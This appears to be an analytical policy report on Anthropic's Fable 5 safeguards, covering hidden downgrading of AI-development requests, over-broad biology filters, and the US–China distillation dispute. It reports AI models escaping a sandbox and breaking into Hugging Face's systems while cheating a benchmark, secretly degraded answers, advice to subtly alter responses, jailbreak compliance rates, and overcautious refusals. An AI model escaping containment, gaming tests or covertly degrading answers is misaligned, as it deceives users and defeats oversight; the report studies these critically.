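After the criticism, Anthropic added a third reason, national security. A spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the United States and its allies lead in advanced chips and in the software that gets the most out of them. The spokesperson said the safeguards were meant to keep Claude from eroding that lead, for example by optimising an adversary's chips. The original passage had listed chip design among its examples but hadn't mentioned adversaries. A reason given only after complaints deserves some suspicion, as it did in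 the court cases about repair locks.

The limit also applied to American universities and start-ups, which is hard to explain if it was aimed at foreign adversaries. Anthropic can fairly reply that it can't easily tell who its users are. Claude has never officially been on sale in China, but resellers there offer access through intermediaries, sometimes for as little as a tenth of the list price. A filter based on what people ask can catch these users when a location check does not.

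Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might now find it nearly impossible to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model. He made this forecast about access in the week of the launch. It does not show that the limit slowed any rival's progress, let alone that it made anyone safer, since a blocked developer could still turn to Opus 4.8 or another company's model.

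### What changed after two days

Anthropic announced the reversal late on Wednesday, June 10, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. The company apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and rewrote the system card the next day.

| | Original limit | Revised limit |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged request in the app | Fable 5 answers with reduced ability | Opus 4.8 answers |
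| Flagged request through the API | Fable 5 answers with reduced ability | Refusal with a reason, or Opus 4.8 if the developer has set that up |
| Notice to the user | None | Every time |
| Stated reach | About 0.03% of traffic | No percentage; the "vast majority" of AI development and research unaffected |

The restricted subjects stayed the same, so Fable 5 still wouldn't help with large-scale training systems or AI chip design. Users who thought Anthropic had flagged a request by mistake could now report it. The company warned that visible limits are easier to work around and that it would have to flag more harmless requests while it improved the filters. It didn't update the 0.03% estimate, so outsiders can't tell how many more requests the visible version catches. One reader of the safety researcher's post had already been switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics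 in a published machine-learning paper. He said Opus 4.8 did the work well enough that he wouldn't have noticed the switch if he hadn't been notified.

Anthropic's own tests give some idea of how much visible filters hinder honest users. On Terminal-Bench, a set of realistic programming tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for the less restricted Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore removed about 70% of the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8 on this test. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate the model because it refused some questions or passed them to Opus 4.8. Testers can at least exclude those answers when a notice identifies them.

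Several critics softened once the limit became visible. Lambert praised the quick change and said it addressed a key concern, though it didn't fully restore his trust. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category of refusals. Mowshowitz considered the matter mostly solved. Others responded to the announcement by saying the company had permanently destroyed their trust.

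The restriction remained, and probably caught more harmless requests than before, so these reactions suggest that secrecy was a large part of what people objected to. But Anthropic apologised at the same time, which may have helped, and a few prominent commentators are not a representative sample of Fable 5's users. Sales are no guide to users' reactions either, because a government order led Anthropic to withdraw the model on June 12.

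### The biology limit and vetted access

Anthropic handled biology differently, announcing the limit, naming the hazard and publishing some of its evidence. In one exercise, six biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5 on protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the three teams without a specialist in plant disease outperformed all three teams that had one. Six teams are very few, but the result suggests that the model can make up for missing expertise, which is what worries people about biological weapons. Anthropic judged that the model still fell short of its threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.

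The company therefore launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked. The day after the launch, Understanding AI's reporter asked "What is protein?" and got a downgrade. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), posted on August 7, Anthropic said it had known the filter was too broad. The alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while the company built a better filter.

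By August, Anthropic had rewritten the filter's rules with expert advice and retrained it. In its tests, biology requests triggered a fallback about 85% less often. Fable 5 could help with lab results, symptoms, biology lessons and more clinical work. It still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, by then Opus 5, so it was unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

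Anthropic says it keeps those subjects blocked because helpful and harmful work can look identical. Scientists grow a dangerous virus to make a live vaccine against it, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. This is a better safety argument than the one Anthropic gave for its limit on AI development, because it is based on a specific harm to strangers. But Anthropic didn't disclose how many dangerous requests the new filter misses, saying only that it would still generally catch them. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the change in the filter is greater accuracy and how much is just leniency. For the next model, Mythos 5.1, *Review of the CB Risk Determination* criticised Anthropic for disclosing no outside assessment of the chemical and biological risks, although the company had let third parties review other risks.

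Anthropic had promised in June to give professional researchers vetted access. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, published in August, the company reported results from its Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that it still blocked life-science research in its most capable model. Howard's complaint about self-exemption therefore applies to biology as well, though here Anthropic said that opening access to scientists was one of its highest priorities.

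By September 1, Anthropic had set up the Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives approved researchers a version with looser biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs' *Claude Fable 5.1 · Claude Mythos 5.1* describes the programme as invite-only, but Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later product page, invites researchers to apply and offers security teams a similar programme. Vetting is less restrictive than a general block, provided Anthropic also admits qualified competitors. Neither programme is for people who study or build AI models, so neither helps the safety researchers who worried about the development limit.

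### What later models do

It is unclear whether Fable 5.1 or Fable 5.2 still limits help with building AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 says in its summary that the model blocks certain tasks in high-risk fields "such as biology and cybersecurity", which could include other, unnamed fields. On the Mythos 5.2 page, Anthropic says it restricts access because of the model's abilities in the same two fields. The omission of AI development doesn't show that the company dropped the limit, since it also left the original limit out of Fable 5's launch announcement.

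A customer could check Fable 5.2 for a visible limit by asking it some harmless questions about training software and watching for a notice. This test could easily miss a hidden limit, so customers have to rely on Anthropic's June statement that users should be able to see which safeguards are in place and why.

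## The dispute over distillation

Claude Fable 5's visible limits covered cyberattacks, biology and distillation (training one model on another's answers), although distillation doesn't by itself hurt anyone. By the time the model came out, Anthropic and OpenAI had spent months accusing Chinese companies of copying their models this way, and three US security agencies later made the same accusation. Most of the evidence is in company logs and intelligence findings, which outsiders can't inspect or reproduce.

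### Anthropic's accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 23, 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Developer | Exchanges | Abilities it was after | How Anthropic identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and account data that led to particular researchers |
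| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, using software tools, data analysis, computer vision | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, using software tools | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

MiniMax accounted for nearly four-fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%. The developers got around Anthropic's ban on sales to China through resellers that spread requests over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic closed. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with other customers' requests.

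In some of its requests, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which produces worked examples for a student model to learn from. A single request like this looks harmless, but Anthropic says it recognised the copying when tens of thousands of similar requests arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The case against MiniMax is the most persuasive. Anthropic noticed the traffic before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. Ordinary customers also try new models quickly, so the switch is weak evidence without the account data and MiniMax's later launch.

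Anthropic published totals and descriptions, but no logs. It has good reason to withhold logs that could reveal how it detects copying, but it could let an outside auditor check a sample. Even complete logs would show only who collected the answers. Measuring how much the answers improved a rival's model would require the rival's training records or an experiment.

In a February letter quoted by Defense One (2026), OpenAI similarly told members of a House committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil its models. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign yet against Anthropic's models, according to Masnick (2026) in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*. On September 30, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distillation too, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

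### Whether copies lose their safeguards

Anthropic has argued publicly that copied models are "unlikely to retain" protections against uses such as making biological weapons, but it gave no test results. The argument is plausible, because some of a vendor's filters are separate programs that a copied model can't learn from the vendor's answers. The copied model would learn Claude's own refusals only if the copier collected them, and a copier that asks about coding would see few. But a copier can add its own safety training, and a model that has learned to write better code has not necessarily learned anything about viruses.

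A fair test would compare a distilled model with a copy of the same original model trained on other data. Suppose the original refuses 90% of harmful requests. Researchers train one copy on Claude's coding answers and another on the same number of coding answers written by people. If the first copy then refuses 60% and the second 62%, further training of any kind would account for 28 of the 30 percentage points lost, and distillation for only two. The researchers would also have to measure whether the first copy had become better at dangerous tasks, since a model that answers questions about pathogens poses little threat if its advice is useless.

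In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported that, under a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The gap is very large, but it may exist because DeepSeek spent less on safety training, not because of distillation.

Researchers at Cisco had tried 50 harmful prompts on several models that January. DeepSeek's R1 answered all of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 86%, and Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model answered 96%. Poor safeguards were common in American models too, and a perfect copy of GPT-4o would not have been much safer than R1. These models are now old. Neither test compared a model with a version of it trained without a rival's answers, so neither can show what effect distillation had.

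The legal commentary *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) proposes that CAISI study whether distillation adds dangerous abilities, whether it transfers or removes safeguards, and whether models anyone can already download would be just as useful for misuse.

### Information sharing, the memorandum and the bill

By April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun cooperating against copying, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting. Anthropic had said in February it was sharing technical signs of copying with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Sharing helps because a copier blocked by one vendor can move to another.

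On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, sent government departments a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. He didn't name any companies. The Next Web reports that the memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies and looking for ways to hold copiers accountable. Kratsios also warned about the removal of security protocols, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. But Asia Times quotes him as conceding that copies made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original".

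A bill in Congress, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, would go further by requiring assessments of such campaigns, creating a public list of those responsible and authorising sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on April 22, a week after it was introduced. An analyst told Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press that Trump might not want to upset President Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing planned for May.

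The bill was still a proposal in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled the best American ones on standard tests. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said the United States could impose sanctions over what he called theft.

### The September advisory

On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

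Their most important finding is that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. They also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

The agencies base their "core" finding on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but scale is a poor measure of importance. If Anthropic's 16 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would contain 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. Yet a small amount of good data can make a large difference late in training. DeepSeek, for example, used about 800,000 examples to train several smaller models to reason.

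Some of the dates in the advisory conflict with public release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out in January. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 or given the wrong dates, but either mistake is a reason for caution about the claims that outsiders can't check.

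The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so Moonshot wouldn't have needed a fraudulent account to learn from it.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Masnick had written in July that several people he spoke to didn't see how this was possible. Fable 5 had been available for three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 came out. Shen (2026) also reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw a lack of evidence for the claim. Fable 5's short availability makes it less likely that it was central to K3, but MiniMax switched targets within a day, which suggests that a prepared copier can work fast.

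If the agencies relied on the American vendors' logs, their advisory is not independent confirmation of what the vendors had said. The agencies may, however, know a great deal that they can't publish.

### Advice to alter answers

The agencies advise American AI companies to detect suspicious accounts, share information, and "subtly alter responses" to suspected copiers so that they gain less from distillation. Three months earlier, Anthropic had apologised for secretly weakening Fable 5's answers about AI development. The agencies' advice is aimed at suspected copying rather than at a subject such as AI development, but a customer whom a vendor wrongly suspects would be in the same position as the researchers who complained in June.

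Even an accurate detector could flag more honest customers than copiers. Suppose 100 of a vendor's 100,000 customers are copiers, and the detector catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. It would flag about 500 honest customers, more than five for every copier it caught. The resellers mix copying with other requests, which makes such mistakes more likely.

Copiers may also cope better with bad answers than honest customers do. The agencies report that the Chinese companies run sophisticated quality checks to detect countermeasures, which a small business asking for help with a spreadsheet probably doesn't do. Blocking the account, or asking its owner for identification, would at least let an honest customer object.

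### Replies from China

On July 20 Сизов wrote that the accused companies had not yet responded to the claims of Anthropic and OpenAI. But Liu Bin, a Chinese assistant foreign minister, had told a conference in Shanghai that the fuss some countries were making about distillation was mistaken and counterproductive. On July 27 Beijing accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

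China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the advisory the day after it appeared, shortly before planned talks between the two countries. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers around the world use, including American ones. The ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

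The ministry is right that the technique is common. Elon Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and that AI companies generally distil one another's models. But that doesn't answer the accusation about fraudulent accounts. The accused companies could answer it by letting an independent auditor see where their training data came from.

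### How much distillation helps

Sokhansanj argues that nobody knows how much distillation contributes to the strongest Chinese models. He points out that DeepSeek, one of China's best developers, had far fewer exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax did. The comparison is useful but covers only Claude. DeepSeek may have collected much more from OpenAI, which separately accused it of distillation.

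Published results vary with what the student model copies. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained fairly small open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged the copies about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the copies had picked up ChatGPT's style but closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks that the copied answers covered well.

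Muennighoff and colleagues found a much larger effect in *s1* (2025). They trained a stronger open model on only 1,000 problems, with step-by-step reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. The open model's score on a difficult mathematics competition roughly doubled. This shows why someone copying a model would want its reasoning as well as its answers, and why vendors try to hide that reasoning.

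Neither team studied a large company that already had a good model and collected billions of tokens. Such a company might gain very little from distillation, or it might save months of work. Researchers could measure the gain by training two copies of a strong open-weight model with the same computing budget and giving only one of them a rival's answers.

### The fair-use contradiction

A week before the advisory, the Justice Department intervened in the copyright lawsuits that the New York Times and other publishers had brought against OpenAI. It told the court on September 1 that training AI on copyrighted text is fair use, so developers don't need the authors' permission. Albanese (2026) reports in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief* that the department argued that having to pay for licences would put American AI companies at a competitive disadvantage. Klaassen (2026) argues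 in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox* that the government is inconsistent, because it defends American companies that train on the world's writing but calls it a malicious attack when Chinese companies train on American models' answers.

Masnick makes the same complaint about the vendors. They built their models from whatever text they could get, and Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over a library of pirated books. He regards both kinds of training as learning and thinks neither should count as theft.

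A good legal reply is that fair use is a defence against a claim of copyright infringement, and an AI model's answers mostly have no copyright to infringe. Even if people are free to learn from those answers, they may not be free to obtain them however they like. The security agencies object to false accounts, evasion of regional bans and breaches of terms, none of which the Justice Department was defending.

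This reply doesn't address the complaint about fairness. Many authors and websites also objected to the use of their work, and some had terms that forbade automated collection. The department's reasoning could even help distillers. *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight* (Sag, 2026) reports that the department distinguished training a model from any infringing text the model later produces. If training is acceptable in itself, it is hard to see why training on Claude's answers would be worse than training on a novelist's chapters.

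A vendor could say that a distilled model competes with it directly, while a chatbot doesn't replace a novel. Newspapers reply that a chatbot can replace a news article. The government's two positions are easiest to reconcile if its aim is to keep American AI companies ahead, since both would help them against Chinese competitors. They are much harder to reconcile as a principle about who owns the results of creative or technical work.

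The two documents may not have been part of a single plan. Fischer and Flynn (2026) report in *Scoop* that the Justice Department's filing surprised key agencies.

### Theft or fraudulent access

Sokhansanj argues that officials misdescribe distillation when they call it theft, as they often do. A distiller never obtains the original model's weights or code. Patent law doesn't fit either, because learning from answers doesn't copy a patented method. Trade secret law requires a company to keep the information secret, but anyone with an account can get the model's ordinary answers.

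The argument would be stronger if copiers had obtained reasoning that the vendor hides. Sokhansanj wrote in July that there was no evidence of this. Anthropic had reported in February that Moonshot was trying to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, but didn't say how well this had worked. The agencies later listed extracting reasoning among the companies' tactics.

Sokhansanj thinks the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is more promising, because using false credentials to return after a vendor has cut off access might violate it. In *United States v. Cuomo*, a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of defendants who had entered other people's details on a public state website to extract protected records. The government could therefore pursue much of the conduct Anthropic describes without giving vendors a new property right in every answer their models produce. That would be a less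 restrictive alternative, because an American start-up that trains on answers from an account it opened honestly would not be committing a crime.

### Cooperation among rivals

Competitors that work together against copying also raise an antitrust question. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google receive most of what American businesses spend on AI models. If they shared a list of suspected copiers and all refused to serve anyone on it, a start-up listed by mistake would lose access to nearly all the leading models at once. They could also use the list to keep out an honest competitor.

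The vendors can reply that they need to share information to catch copiers who spread their requests across several companies, as the agencies say the Chinese developers do. Sokhansanj supports a targeted safe harbour, a legal guarantee that sharing certain information won't count as an antitrust violation. He suggests the government could base its guidance on an existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information, which Congress had extended only to September 30, 2026.

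A safe harbour could cover technical signs of fraud, such as payment details and network addresses, without covering decisions about whom to serve. Each vendor would do its own investigations of flagged customers and hear their appeals. This would be slower than a common blacklist, but one company's mistake would be less likely to shut a customer out everywhere.

### The open-weight letter

The release of Kimi K3 also led to talk in Washington of restricting Chinese open-weight models. On July 22, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed-model companies would benefit from greater scrutiny of open-weight models.

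Two days later, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies published an open letter defending open weights. They argued that open models increase competition and assure customers they won't be locked into one provider. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Nvidia's copy of the letter, asks policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation. The companies accept that unlawful copying from closed models is a real problem but want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" to deal with it.

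Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). A later list also includes Amazon. When Microsoft stopped accepting names, it put the total at more than 270 companies and organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported on July 29 that Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that had declined to sign.

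Signing the letter committed OpenAI to very little, because it allows action against unlawful copying. OpenAI could therefore sign it in July and accuse Moonshot in September without contradicting itself. The signatories also had commercial interests. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run their own models, while cheap open models could reduce what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge as both prepare to sell shares to the public.

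On July 27 Anthropic published an explanation by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models as a category. He said it wanted to keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. One of his worries was that a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence such as a vaccine would take years. He said testing before release should settle such questions.

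Critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. The Next Web quotes one who wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy", but also reports that Amodei has argued for years that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. His proposed tests would also apply to Anthropic's own models, which makes them more believable as a safety measure than a crackdown on distillation, which would burden Anthropic far less.

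An incident that July gave both sides an argument. During a test, OpenAI models escaped from their restricted environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. This showed how dangerous capable models can be, but safety limits on closed models also hindered the victim. Axios reports that when Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, closed models refused to help because of security concerns, so the company used open models that it could run itself.

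### Three interests behind one rule

A rule against distillation could protect the public, preserve an American lead or protect a vendor's income. Each purpose would justify a different scope for the rule and require different evidence.

| Purpose | Whom the rule should cover | Best evidence for it | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public safety | Anyone who makes a dangerous copy without adequate safeguards | Weak safeguards in some models from an accused company | Whether distillation weakened them or added dangerous abilities |
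| National advantage | Foreign competitors | Vendors' logs and the agencies' findings about large-scale collection | How much the copying narrows the American lead |
| Vendor's income | All competitors, but not the vendor itself | Contract bans on training competing models, and economic models of cheap copies | How many sales vendors lose to copies, and how much research they cut as a result |

Vendors' contracts fit the commercial purpose best. They restrict distillation by American start-ups as well as Chinese companies, whether or not the resulting model is safe, while vendors distil their own models to make cheaper versions. Sen and colleagues use an economic model to explain why a vendor would want such a ban, but they do not estimate how much income Anthropic or OpenAI has lost.

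National advantage explains the government's measures better. The memorandum and the advisory focus on China, though Musk had described the same practice among American companies. Anthropic argues that distillation lets Chinese developers get around limits on the sale of advanced chips, and Just Security adds that copied abilities could reach China's military. Both concerns would be reasonable if the copying were large-scale. But Chinese military researchers have allegedly already used Meta's freely available models, so blocking distillation wouldn't remove the military risk. Blocking it could also leave American businesses with fewer cheap models.

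The safety purpose has the least direct evidence, and Amodei's proposal to test all capable models would address it more precisely. A test can find an unsafe model however its developer trained it, and a distilled model with good safeguards could pass. But the United States can't make a developer in Beijing submit a model for testing before publishing its weights. If experiments showed that distillation gave such developers dangerous abilities they couldn't otherwise get, cutting off fraudulent access would be one of the few ways to prevent the harm in time.
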